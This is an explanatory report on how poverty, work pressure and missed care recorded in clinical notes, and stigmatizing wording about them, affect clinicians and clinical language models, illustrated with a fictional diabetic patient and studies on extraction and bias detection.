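# Bias in clinical language models: how poverty, work pressure and missed care recorded in patient notes affect what the models do

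## Clinical notes, the software that reads them, and what bias means here

A clinical note is a clinician's record of an encounter with a patient. It covers what the patient reported, what the examination and tests found, how the clinician interprets this and what should happen next. If a patient mentions that he could not afford a drug or leave work for an appointment, the clinician may record some version of that too. Hospitals now use software to predict, summarise and advise from these notes, and such remarks can change its output in ways that help or harm the patient.

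### The note and the record around it

The note is part of the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file on a patient. Some of that file is structured fields: diagnosis codes, test results, prescriptions, and appointments with a status such as "attended" or "no-show" (the patient neither came nor cancelled). The rest is free text. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, a systematic review, explains why clinicians use both. Codes are easy to search, count and bill from, but the available codes may be too narrow for what the clinician wants to express, and finding the right one takes effort during a busy clinic.

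The fields mostly lack reasoning. *Multimodal data for predictive medicine*, a review of data use in anaesthesia and intensive care, gives the example of a low blood pressure reading, which a table can hold, though adding that septic shock is the likely cause takes a sentence. Similarly, the appointment field records that a patient did not come, but the reason, if anyone wrote it down, is in a sentence elsewhere. Such sentences are harder for software to process than fields because clinicians describe the same thing in many ways, with local abbreviations, jargon and typing errors.

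*Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies whose note writers included physicians, nurses, physician assistants, social workers and pharmacists, among others. Increasingly, software writes the first draft. "Ambient" documentation tools record and transcribe the conversation in the consulting room, then generate text that the clinician edits and signs. In the California clinics studied in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), clinicians could insert up to four drafted sections into a note: the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan. A remark about money or working hours would normally appear in the history or the plan.

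The next clinician reads the note, and billing staff, quality auditors, researchers and the patient may read it too. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, requires that patients can see their notes online, promptly and for free. According to *How Digitization of Patient Access Empowered Patients*, a post by the US government's health IT office (ASTP/ONC), 65 percent of people looked at their records online in 2024, and 80 percent of those using a patient portal viewed clinical notes there.

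### Four jobs for software

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is the general name for software that works on medical text. It does four jobs that matter here:

- It predicts a risk, such as the chance that a patient returns to hospital within a month or misses the next appointment.
- It extracts facts, turning a sentence about the price of insulin into a coded entry that a database can count.
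- It summarises a long chart for whoever takes over the patient's care.
- It advises on a decision: how urgent the case is, which drug to try, whether to refer.

American hospitals use AI for prediction, extraction, summarising and decision support. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Seventy percent used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and 59 percent to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. In 45 percent, AI generated or suggested billing codes from the chart, which is a form of extraction. A third used it to summarise charts for nursing handoffs, 54 percent for decision support and 41 percent to recommend treatments. The most common use, at 73 percent, was ambient documentation, in which AI helps to write the notes.

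These figures count hospitals, so a hospital with one small pilot can count the same as one that uses a tool on every ward. Individual doctors report less use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28 percent of physicians used AI to generate chart summaries and 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis. Not every tool reads free text, either. Richwine and colleagues point out that predictive AI often relies on structured data. A missed visit may therefore reach a risk model only as a no-show in the appointment field, with no reason attached.

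Most software that reads clinical notes uses one of two kinds of model. One is a trained classifier, which learns from many past records, each paired with a label, the recorded outcome it has to predict (such as whether the patient was readmitted or attended an appointment). Each feature of a record, such as a word, a code or a count of missed visits, has a numerical weight. Training adjusts these weights until the model's predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The model then uses the same weights to turn a new patient's record into a probability.

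A large language model (LLM) learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word fragment from all the text before it. Further training makes its replies more useful. Given a note and an instruction, it writes its answer one fragment at a time, and every word of the note can affect that answer, including words irrelevant to the question.

A classifier depends heavily on its label, and the recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters. For example, a clinic may want to know who needs help getting to appointments but have records only of who missed them. Proxies, which are recorded items that stand in for unrecorded information, cause a related problem. A postal code can stand in for income, and a run of missed visits can stand in for a job with unpredictable hours.

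### One patient, three notes

This report uses a fictional patient, Mr. Ellis, as its example throughout. He is 46, has type 2 diabetes and loads trucks at a warehouse. His insulin costs him $160 a month, and toward the end of each month he injects about half the prescribed dose to make the insulin last. In the spring he missed two clinic visits because his employer changed his shifts at short notice.

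His situation is common. In the American Diabetes Association's *New Survey* (2026), nearly 40 percent of the insulin users polled paid more than $150 a month. In a national survey with data from 2021, 20.4 percent of 495 insulin users under 65 had rationed insulin to save money by skipping, reducing or delaying it, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2023).

Laws that limit what patients pay have not closed the gap. According to KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private Coverage* (2026), twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia cap insulin charges for people with private insurance. Utah's cap is $30 for a 30-day supply, but it does not apply to employers that fund their own health plans, and we can assume Mr. Ellis works for one of them.

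*Patient-reported affordability of insulin and diabetes supplies* (Ghule, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 173 Utah adults whose health plans fall under the state's insulin cap, three years after the cap took effect. Half had taken less insulin, left a prescription unfilled, switched type or made some similar change because of cost. The true share may well be lower, because only 3.5 percent of the people invited completed the survey and qualified for it, and those with money trouble had more reason to answer. The study still shows that some patients ration insulin even though they have insurance and live in a state with a cap.

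The price of insulin and the shifting work schedule are socioeconomic barriers, circumstances that make care harder to get or follow. Health databases usually list them under social determinants of health (SDOH), the living conditions that affect health. Mr. Ellis's use of his insulin is an example of non-adherence, which means not taking a treatment as agreed, whatever the reason.

Three clinicians could describe him in three ways. (HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months; 9.6 percent is well above the usual target.) The first note gives his reasons:

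> 46-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c 9.6%. Takes about half his prescribed insulin late in the month because he cannot afford the $160 refill. Missed visits in March and May because his warehouse changed his shifts at short notice.

The bare note records only the behaviour:

> 46-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c 9.6%. Non-adherent to insulin. No-show in March and May.

And the blaming note:

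> 46-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c 9.6%. Noncompliant with insulin again, claims he "can't afford" it. Failed to come in March and May and blames his job. Not motivated to manage his diabetes.

The last of these is an example of stigmatizing language, wording that doubts, blames or belittles the patient beyond what the facts require. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found such wording in about 1 in 15 hospital admission notes of patients with diabetes. The example is modeled on paired sentences in *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In one pair, a man "has not been able to consistently take his diuretics" because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy. In the stigmatizing version he is "intermittently noncompliant", and the word "trouble" is in quotation marks, as if he had invented the difficulty.

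Huang and colleagues define blame as language that attributes non-adherence to the patient's own failings and leaves out the barriers. Their example shows that a writer can also mention a barrier while sneering at it. The blaming note on Mr. Ellis does this too, so it contains more of the facts than the bare note. A careful reader could recover the cost problem from the blaming note but not from the bare one.

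Researchers disagree about whether a bare note counts as blaming the patient. Huang and colleagues list "no-showed" as a blaming expression, and Zhou and colleagues include "nonadherence" among the 251 terms they searched for as stigmatizing. There is a good case for separating bare notes from blaming ones because they need different fixes. Rewording can fix a blaming note, but a bare note needs more information. For example, "did not take insulin as prescribed" is gentler than "non-adherent" but just as uninformative.

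A model can also go wrong on the three notes in three ways. It may respond to the man's poverty itself, which only the note with reasons states plainly. It may treat his missed doses and visits as a fixed trait when the note offers no other explanation. Or it may respond to the note's tone. An experimenter can separate these errors with a counterfactual test, running the model on two versions of a case that differ in one detail and comparing the outputs.

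### What counts as bias

In this report, bias means a difference in a model's output that the patient's medical need does not justify and that leaves the patient worse off. The difference is between the output the patient received and the output the same patient would have received, with the same illness, if the note had described their circumstances differently or if their circumstances had been easier.

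Suppose Mr. Ellis arrives at an emergency department vomiting and confused, with very high blood sugar. Many US departments sort patients by the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. If a model suggests level 2 when his file contains the note that gives reasons, but level 3 when it contains the note that blames him, then it has undertriaged him in the second case, meaning it rated him less urgent than the clinical facts warrant. He waits longer even though his need is the same, which is bias under any definition.

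Overtriage, a rating more urgent than the facts warrant, is harder to judge because it may bring him quicker care, or tests he did not need and will have to pay for.

Both parts of the definition matter. A man who runs short of insulin every month is more likely to end up in hospital, so a model that gives him a higher risk score for that reason may be correctly reflecting his medical need. It may also be well calibrated, meaning that about 20 percent of the patients it gives a 20 percent risk have the outcome. Formal fairness measures extend such checks to groups of patients. Whether the higher score makes him worse off depends on what the hospital does with it.

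*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, an evaluation of more than 30,000 model decisions, comes close to the simpler definition of bias as any response to a social detail, but it covers only descriptors that should be irrelevant "to a specific clinical decision". This limit matters because Mr. Ellis's bank balance is irrelevant to how sick he is in the emergency department but highly relevant to which insulin he should go home with.

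The same facts also have legitimate uses. A clinician who learns that the patient cannot afford his insulin can look for a suitable cheaper one, and Ghule and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are well placed to spot unexpectedly high charges and steer patients to alternatives their plan covers. A clinic can offer an evening visit or a video call to someone whose shifts change, or arrange a ride for someone without a car. The facts also matter for dosing. An HbA1c of 9.6 percent in a man who takes all his insulin suggests that he needs more. In a man who takes half, the first step is to fix the supply, because raising the prescribed dose could push his blood sugar dangerously low once he can afford to inject all of it. A model that treated the two cases equally would therefore give poor advice.

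Good care and bias are sometimes hard to tell apart. Suggesting a cheaper drug is good care if the patient hears what the other options are, and if the drug suits him or he would realistically go without otherwise. It is bias if a model reads "warehouse worker" and silently drops a better drug from the list because it is expensive, though the output may look much the same.

### The same sentence, different tasks

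It is therefore impossible to sort the sentences in a note into safe and dangerous ones. An example is the most sympathetic line in the file, which records that Mr. Ellis missed two visits because his warehouse changed his shifts.

ASTP/ONC lists readmission and appointment no-shows among the outcomes that predictive AI scores for individual patients. Hospitals use such tools both to direct follow-up care and to run their schedules, and equally accurate predictions could affect a patient differently in each use. If a patient misses visits because of work, a tool used for follow-up care may prompt a nurse to call him. A tool used for scheduling may lead the clinic to book another patient into his slot, so that when he does get away from work, he waits or gets half the time.

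Extraction can record the line as a work-related barrier, which a social worker could act on, or as non-adherence, which stays in his record from clinic to clinic. A short summary may keep "two no-shows" and leave out the shifts, so the next doctor doesn't see the explanation the first doctor recorded. An LLM asked for advice might propose fewer trips to the clinic, or advise against referring him to a specialist on the grounds that he is unlikely to turn up.

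Removing such lines before the software reads the note would prevent some of the harm, but it would also remove the only recorded reason for the man's high blood sugar.

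## How hardship and missed care are written into the record

Mr. Ellis's shift changes are in his file only because somebody heard about them and typed them in. His two no-shows didn't depend on that, because when a patient doesn't arrive, a receptionist or the scheduling software changes the appointment's status, which completes the calendar entry. Behaviour therefore enters the record more or less automatically, while the reason for it has to pass through several people, any of whom can leave it out.

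### From the conversation to the chart

The patient first has to mention the reason. Mr. Ellis might not, if he is embarrassed about money or assumes that a doctor can do nothing about his shifts. He might also tell someone who doesn't write in the chart, such as the pharmacist who quotes him the price. Whether he tells the doctor depends largely on what the doctor asks. "Are you taking your insulin?" invites a yes or a no, and a doctor who hears "not always" can write that down without asking why. To learn about the $160, the doctor has to ask a second question, in a visit that may have several other problems to cover.

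Doctors may write "non-adherent" because it is one word that every colleague understands, while explaining the reason takes a sentence. Habit may also play a part. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, suggest that the profession may have come to accept such words as a stand-in for barriers like financial hardship or distrust of medicine. If so, a doctor who writes "noncompliant" may know about the patient's financial hardship, but the next person to read the note won't.

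Later notes often repeat the first one. Sun and colleagues studied the history and physical, the long note covering a patient's story, examination and plan, partly because other clinicians take information from it for their own progress notes and discharge summaries. If it says "non-adherent to insulin" without giving a reason, a colleague who copies the phrase cannot recover the reason from the note. Templates also repeat words. When Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) searched notes for loaded terms in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, they told their reviewers to count any that came from standard template text as neutral. That seems right, since nobody chose those words for the particular patient.

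Finally, coders turn some of the text into codes. ICD-10-CM, the US code set for diagnoses, has one code for patients who deliberately take less of a drug than prescribed because of financial hardship and another for those who do so for other reasons. It also has a code for a stressful work schedule. A coder working from the note that gives Mr. Ellis's reasons could use the hardship code, but one working from the bare note could record only that he did not follow his treatment.

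### Why patients miss doses and visits

The missing reason is often money, as in the Utah insulin survey. The evidence on missed visits is more mixed. Stegman, Lucarelli-Baldwin and Ural (2023), in *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines*, describe a telephone survey at a clinic for high-risk pregnancies where patients missed 28 percent of appointments. The women cited transport, scheduling problems and having nobody to look after a child or a sick relative, but also oversleeping and forgetting. The researchers reached only 41 percent of the 261 patients, and those without a working phone or a free hour were presumably harder to reach. "Scheduling problems" could also mean either a changed shift at a warehouse or a clash with another appointment.

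In another survey covered by the same review, many women who had missed visits did not know why the clinic was seeing them and did not think the care was useful. A better explanation might have helped them more than help with transport. A clinician who later reads only "no-show" in the record can't tell whether the patient couldn't come or saw no point in coming.

No-show rates differ by social group. In one study of 44 clinics, patients missed 23 percent of appointments overall, and Black and Hispanic patients missed them about twice as often as white patients. At a mammography service, the odds of missing an appointment were 2.64 times as high for Black patients as for other patients. Stegman and colleagues think that living conditions, trust and culture probably explain more of these gaps than any genetic difference. Individual behaviour is much harder to predict. Physicians at a prenatal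 clinic tried to predict at the first visit who would miss the next one, but could not.

### Doubt, blame and maligning

When a clinician describes a patient's behaviour, the wording can add a judgment. Huang and colleagues sort stigmatizing language into doubt, blame and maligning.

**Doubt** is language that suggests the patient's account is untrue or unreliable, such as "patient claimed" and, in some cases, quotation marks. Barcelona and colleagues also include "evidentials", which present what the patient felt as hearsay. These are hard to judge, because "patient reports chest pain" is an ordinary way to write a history. One note in their review has "patient states that the wound 'busted open'", where the quotation marks mostly draw attention to how the man talks. "Poor historian", a stock phrase for someone who gives an unclear account, also expresses doubt. Medical Economics, a trade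 magazine, reports that researchers would replace it with something specific, such as "patient is uncertain of some details".

**Blaming language** presents the patient as responsible for the problem. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* quotes examples from diabetes notes, including "Patient failed to show up to endocrine follow up" and "Noncompliant with insulin regimen".

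**Maligning** means disparaging the patient's character or manner, for example with the words "belligerent" or "drug seeking". A clinician may have good reason to warn colleagues that a patient hit someone, but calling the patient "belligerent" leaves out what happened.

Other researchers classify stigmatizing language differently. Jenny Park and colleagues read 600 notes for *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* and identified five categories: questioning the patient's credibility, disapproval, stereotyping, portraying the patient as difficult, and announcing decisions unilaterally. Stereotypes can be directly about poverty. Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*, give the example of assuming that homeless patients have no real medical complaints.

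### How common such language is

Published estimates of how common stigmatizing language is in patient notes range from under 3 percent to over half, depending on what the researchers counted. In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language*, Gracie Himmelstein, David Bates and Li Zhou searched admission notes from one academic hospital for words that professional language guides advise against. Sun and colleagues picked 15 descriptors, including "noncompliant", "refused" and "agitated", and hand-labeled 6,818 sentences from notes at a Chicago medical center. They then trained a classifier to tell negative uses from positive ones ("has been compliant") and irrelevant ones ("non-compliant balloon"). Apakama and colleagues had OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 read emergency department notes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public research database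 of hospital records from Boston. CHCS, a US health policy organization, summarizes a study of patients with substance use disorder.

| Source | Text searched | What counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Examination of Stigmatizing Language* | 48,651 admission notes | Words on condition-specific lists | 2.5% of notes |
| Apakama and colleagues | 50,000 emergency notes | Wording GPT-4 judged to be biased | 6.5% of notes |
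| Apakama and colleagues | 500 discharge summaries | The same | 7.4% of notes |
| Sun and colleagues | 40,113 history and physical notes | Negative use of 15 descriptors | 8.2% of patients |
| CHCS | Notes on patients with substance use disorder | Terms such as "alcoholic" or "user" | 61% of patients |

The share of notes containing stigmatizing language can also be far higher than in the table. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found such language in 42.8 to 59.1 percent of history and physical notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. Doctors' language surely doesn't differ twentyfold between hospitals, so most of the spread must come from the studies' methods.

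Reported rates differ partly because some studies count patients and others count notes. A patient with thirty notes is counted if any one of them contains the language, so the share of patients will exceed the share of notes even if the wording is identical. Rates also depend on the population, since there are many disparaging terms for addiction, and on the setting. In the Chicago data, the odds of a negative descriptor were much lower in outpatient notes.

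The word list probably matters most. Himmelstein and colleagues listed "failure" among their stigmatizing words, and it appears 25,899 times in their admission notes, presumably mostly in diagnoses such as heart failure. They flagged only 1,197 notes, but a cruder search would have flagged many more. Researchers also disagree about "compliant". Sun and colleagues treated "has been compliant" as positive, while a study of psychiatric nursing notes in the review by Barcelona and colleagues scored "compliant" as negative. Landi and colleagues found that the same term can be neutral in one specialty and stigmatizing in another, so a single correct list is unlikely.

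Having a model read the whole sentence avoids some of this, but it introduces the model's own judgment. GPT-4 flagged "snorting and injecting heroin to cope with pain" as judgmental, though many doctors would call that a relevant fact. Two clinicians who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 84 percent of the flags and found biased wording in about 4 percent of the notes it had not flagged. If those rates held for all 50,000 notes, about 9 percent would contain biased wording, rather than the 6.5 percent that GPT-4 flagged.

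The same review by Barcelona and colleagues includes a survey of 22,959 patients who had read their notes. About one in ten (2,411) had felt judged or offended by something in an outpatient note.

The differences between groups of patients are more consistent than the overall rates, and all three ways of counting show more of this language about poorer patients. In the Mount Sinai notes, GPT-4 flagged 8.9 percent of notes about patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and 3.3 percent of notes about patients with commercial insurance. It flagged 27.0 percent of notes about homeless patients and 5.5 percent of notes about people with housing. In Chicago, the odds of a negative descriptor were 2.66 times as high for Medicaid patients as for the privately insured, after adjustment for race, illness and other factors. In CHCS, the rates are 70 percent for Medicaid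 and 57 percent for commercial insurance.

The pattern is similar for race. Sun and colleagues found that Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of white patients of having a negative descriptor. About 11 percent of Black patients had one, compared with 4 percent of white patients. Himmelstein and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.67 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter over a base of 2.5 percent. They also found almost no clustering by author, so a few hostile writers cannot explain the gap. In the study that CHCS summarizes, the difference between Black and white patients disappeared after adjustment.

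These gaps could arise without any prejudice. Someone who can't afford a drug is more likely to go without it, which gives a doctor more occasions to write "noncompliant". Sun and colleagues adjusted for many things, but not for how often patients had missed doses or visits. Apakama and colleagues made no adjustments, and GPT-4 flagged 32.2 percent of notes on visits for substance use, which is more common among homeless people. The gaps probably reflect both harsher descriptions of the same conduct and ordinary descriptions of conduct that hardship made more frequent. A randomized comparison of how clinicians describe identical patients would separate these two causes better than another word count.

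### What the wording does to clinicians who read it

Randomized experiments have tested what happens when a colleague reads the note. *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care* (Undark, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Somnath Saha, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues; Saha and Beach later co-wrote Huang. They gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes with the same medical facts about a man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. In the neutral note, he "still has 10/10 pain" and is "not tolerating" his oxygen mask. In the other, he insists that his pain is "still a 10" and "refuses" the mask.

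Readers of the stigmatizing note had a lower opinion of the patient, averaging 20.3 against 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. The residents, who also chose his treatment, treated his pain less aggressively if they had read that note, at 4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. Yet 45 percent of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient.

The two notes differed in about twenty places, so a single "noncompliant" in an otherwise plain note probably has a smaller effect. Some of the differences were signs of poverty rather than insults. The stigmatizing note mentioned that the man spent time with friends outside a McDonald's and that his girlfriend asked for a bus token. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hostile wording from the effect of describing the man as poor. In a better note, the request for a bus token would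 be a useful clue that he has trouble getting to the hospital.

Sheth, Wilson and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (2025). They randomly assigned 366 medical students to read a neutral or a stigmatizing description of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing description chose less effective treatment, but the wording accounted for only about 1.3 percent of the variation in choices. Students with more teaching on addiction chose better, which suggests that clinical knowledge partly protects patients from the effects of stigmatizing notes.

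Blame may also make clinicians miss other information. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) had 169 residents and students listen to recorded handoffs, the short briefings that doctors give each other when a shift changes. After a blaming version, 77 percent correctly answered a question about a key clinical detail, compared with 93 percent after a neutral one. Handoffs that expressed doubt had no such effect, and the difference across all kinds of biased handoff was small enough to be chance. Only two patients' stories contained blame, so other features of those stories could explain the result. It is still plausible, because a listener busy forming a view of the patient may not take in the instruction about her blood sugar.

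All three experiments used trainees and invented or disguised patients. Singh (2026), in *Deadly Stigma*, studied real patients just above and just below a body mass index of 30, the threshold for being labeled obese in the record. The two groups were about equally ill, but clinicians put less effort into diagnosing patients just above the threshold. Among patients whose clinicians used the most stigmatizing language, the hospital death rate was about 1.3 percentage points higher just above the threshold than just below it. That would be an enormous effect, since only about 1 percent of patients die, and the statistical evidence that these clinicians differed from the rest is weak. The study needs to be repeated at other hospitals before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

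### The case for writing "non-adherent"

Doctors still need to record missed doses. Saha himself told Undark that otherwise the next doctor might prescribe too much. Suppose Mr. Ellis goes into hospital and the chart lists only his prescribed insulin. Nurses will give him the full amount, about twice what he has lately been injecting, and his blood sugar could fall dangerously low. Even a note as flawed as "non-adherent to insulin" would warn them that he had been taking less.

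This is a strong argument against banning the word, but a weaker defense of using it without explanation. "Takes about half his insulin late in the month because of cost" gives the same warning, and nurses also learn from it how much he takes and when. Singh sensibly instructed the LLM that rated the notes to count "non-compliance" as judgmental when the writer gives no reason for it. When the doctor doesn't know the reason, writing that nobody has asked yet would at least prompt the next clinician to ask.

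Rewriting a note in neutral language can remove useful clinical information. One of the blaming handoffs used by Wesevich and colleagues concerned an underweight toddler whose mother had said, "I'm afraid of overfeeding my baby." The speaker called this "shocking". The neutral version omits both that judgment and the mother's fear, which is probably the most useful thing a doctor could know about why the child isn't eating enough.

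### Notes drafted by AI scribes

Ambient documentation tools, often called AI scribes, might change which reasons reach the chart, because the doctor doesn't have to type the extra sentence. If Mr. Ellis says in the consulting room that his warehouse moved his shifts, the software can include it even if the doctor would have left it out. Some of the doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* thought the longer AI notes might capture parts of the visit that would otherwise go unrecorded. But they also disliked the length and the editing, and a doctor trimming a long draft may well cut the remark about the warehouse first. A scribe also can't record the answer to a question nobody asked, or what the patient told the pharmacist.

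General tests of AI scribes' notes give some reason for caution. The American College of Physicians' *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarizes an evaluation in which AI notes consistently scored below those of human clinicians, with thoroughness among their weakest areas. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review, cites one study in which 70 percent of drafts contained at least one error and another in which the tools omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3 percent of the key clinical elements. These figures don't distinguish a lost remark about money from a lost drug allergy, so they don't show whether scribes keep patients' reasons better or worse than doctors do.

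*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, a study of more than 20,000 notes from annual visits, acknowledges that clinicians who accept an AI scribe may differ from those who don't. They may already have written fuller notes, for example, so a difference between the two groups' notes may not come from the scribe. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each AI draft with the version that the clinician signed, which can show who added or removed a stigmatizing term. But a search for terms will not catch a missing reason. If the draft turns "I can't afford it" into "takes insulin inconsistently", it may contain none of the listed terms, and only someone who compares it with the recording of the visit would notice that the reason was missing.

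## How software turns notes into data and summaries

Hospital staff can't reread every chart for remarks about money and shift work, so a hospital that wants to find patients like Mr. Ellis needs software that turns those remarks into entries a social worker can search. The software has to find the right passage, classify the barrier to care it describes, check that the barrier is real, current and the patient's own, and connect it to the missed doses or visits. An error at any of these steps can keep his reasons for missing care out of the searchable entries.

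### From a sentence to a database entry

The simplest way to find a passage is to search for words on a list. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, built such a list for a Boston hospital group. They started with terms from screening questionnaires and earlier studies, then added synonyms and phrases with similar meanings. A list like this would probably catch "cannot afford" but could easily miss "his warehouse changed his shifts at short notice", which contains no standard word for hardship. An LLM might well understand that sentence, but Wang and colleagues gave their LLMs only the passages that the word search had already matched, with 150 characters of context on either side.

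The software then assigns the passage to a category, so it can record only the barriers its designers thought of. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early test of LLMs for this job, had categories for employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. None of these covers money, so even a perfect version of the model could not have recorded the $160 refill. The shift changes would come under employment, but an entry reading "employed" would not help a clinic book him. Wang and colleagues do have a financial category, as well as a subcategory for miscellaneous job problems, but that subcategory was the only one of their 23 with fewer than ten test passages.

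Software also has to account for context. "Denies trouble affording insulin" shares most of its words with a complaint about the price. *Applying text-mining to clinical notes* describes software that had difficulty with "Mother of patient had language barrier", because the problem was the mother's, and that confused being home alone when a symptom began with living alone. Wang and colleagues instructed their LLMs to extract only current, confirmed facts about the patient and to ignore history, relatives and hypothetical remarks. That is sensible, but a strict reading of "current" could exclude Mr. Ellis's shift changes in March and May, even though his employer could change his shifts again next month.

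Many systems do not take the last step of connecting the barrier to the behaviour. Both of these teams' systems only label a passage with a category. A database could then hold "financial hardship" in one column and "non-adherent" in another, with no sign that the first explains the second.

Cruder software loses the patient's reason altogether. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* gives the example "I'm exhausted, so I didn't go for a walk today". A rule that searches for "didn't go" records this as non-adherence and leaves out the exhaustion. The same rule would make the note that gives Mr. Ellis's reasons almost the same as the one that omits them.

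Splitting a note into sentences can have the same effect. Guevara's models processed one sentence at a time, and they made some errors because the information they needed was elsewhere in the note. Suppose a doctor had written "Missed visits in March and May. Warehouse keeps changing his shifts." The first sentence alone records two missed visits but not the shift changes that may explain them.

### How much extraction finds

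Researchers score extraction by precision, the share of the software's entries that are correct, and recall, the share of true mentions it finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Wang's word rules had a precision of 0.96 but a recall of 0.68. The best LLMs, GPT-5 and its smaller version, reached an F1 of 0.89 on the broad categories, and combining rules with LLMs raised this to 0.92. The word rules had also selected the 226 test passages, so a sentence that matched no rule could not count as a miss. Recall over whole notes is therefore probably lower.

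Guevara and colleagues reported average F1 scores of about 0.7, but scores varied widely between categories. Their models' best score for any mention of a relationship was 0.96, and their best for transport was 0.53. Only 3 percent of the training sentences mentioned any of the six topics, so the models had few examples of the rarer topics to learn from. On notes from a different hospital system, the averages fell to between 0.5 and 0.6.

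Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025), in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, report F1 scores above 0.9 for identifying 21 social factors, and above 0.84 when the model also had to give the details of each one. However, models trained on one set of notes had more trouble with another. The notes came from four institutions, including a psychiatric hospital and the Mayo Clinic, and what clinicians wrote down varied substantially between them. A hospital that buys an extractor should therefore test it on its own notes, even if the seller reports a high score.

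For the same reason, showing a model local examples helps. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 52 LLMs on 87 tasks built from real clinical text. Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved 51 of the models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning improved only two. The models did worst at matching text to standard medical codes, scoring around 15 out of 100 even with examples. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are out of date, but a hospital that wants billing or diagnosis codes should test that step separately.

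Even imperfect extraction from notes finds far more social factors than diagnosis codes do. Guevara's models identified 45 of 48 patients whose notes mentioned an adverse social circumstance, and the codes identified one. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, the model identified 95.8 percent of patients with any social factor, and the codes identified 2.8 percent. These comparisons somewhat overstate the models' performance, because a patient counts as identified if just one factor is detected. The French categories also included marital status, tobacco and alcohol, which doctors record routinely, and the model did worse on income, housing and employment status, which matter most here. The improvement over the codes was still large when Guevara and colleagues scored whether the model had found the right adverse circumstances for each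 patient, with an F1 of 0.71 for the model and 0.17 for the codes.

Prescription data has a similar gap. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* reports that records rarely contain a code for why a patient stopped a drug, such as cost or side effects. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes* used an LLM to check whether patients had actually started the weight-loss and diabetes drugs they were prescribed. Within three months of the first semaglutide prescription, notes confirmed that the patient had started the drug in only 37.5 percent of cases. Some of the other patients may have started without anyone writing it down. Still, a prescription is poor evidence that a patient is taking a drug, and Mr. Ellis's prescription record would show a full dose of insulin every month.

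There is less evidence on extracting the reasons themselves. For *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, people with HIV and their clinicians helped label 15,480 sentences from patients' messages by what was getting in the way of treatment. The best fine-tuned model (one further trained on labeled examples of the task) had an F1 score of 0.83, which fell to 0.71 on outside data. On that data, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 often answered "None" when there was a barrier. This mistake is worse than confusing two barriers, because a social worker who gets the wrong category may still call the patient.

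It is less clear whether extractors are equally accurate for different groups of patients. Guevara and colleagues added a race or gender to invented sentences, which should not have changed the labels the models assigned. For adverse circumstances, the label changed in 9.9 percent of sentence pairs with their fine-tuned models and 18.2 percent with ChatGPT. This test measures stability, but a stable model can still miss more barriers in one group's notes than in another's. To measure that difference, a hospital would have to label real notes from each group, including poorer and better-off patients, and compare recall.

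### Detectors of stigmatizing language

Other software looks for stigmatizing wording, for example to audit a department's notes or to alert a doctor before signing. Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, searched discharge summaries in the MIMIC-IV database for 89 keywords, then trained models to classify each use of a keyword from the ten words on either side. Their best models used BERT, a small language model that represents a word by numbers that depend on its neighbours, so "compliant" gets different numbers after "has been" than after "not". Of the 1,603 passages they labeled for compliance, 893 were negative, 439 neutral and 271 positive. Flagging every match as negative would have been wrong for about 44 percent of them.

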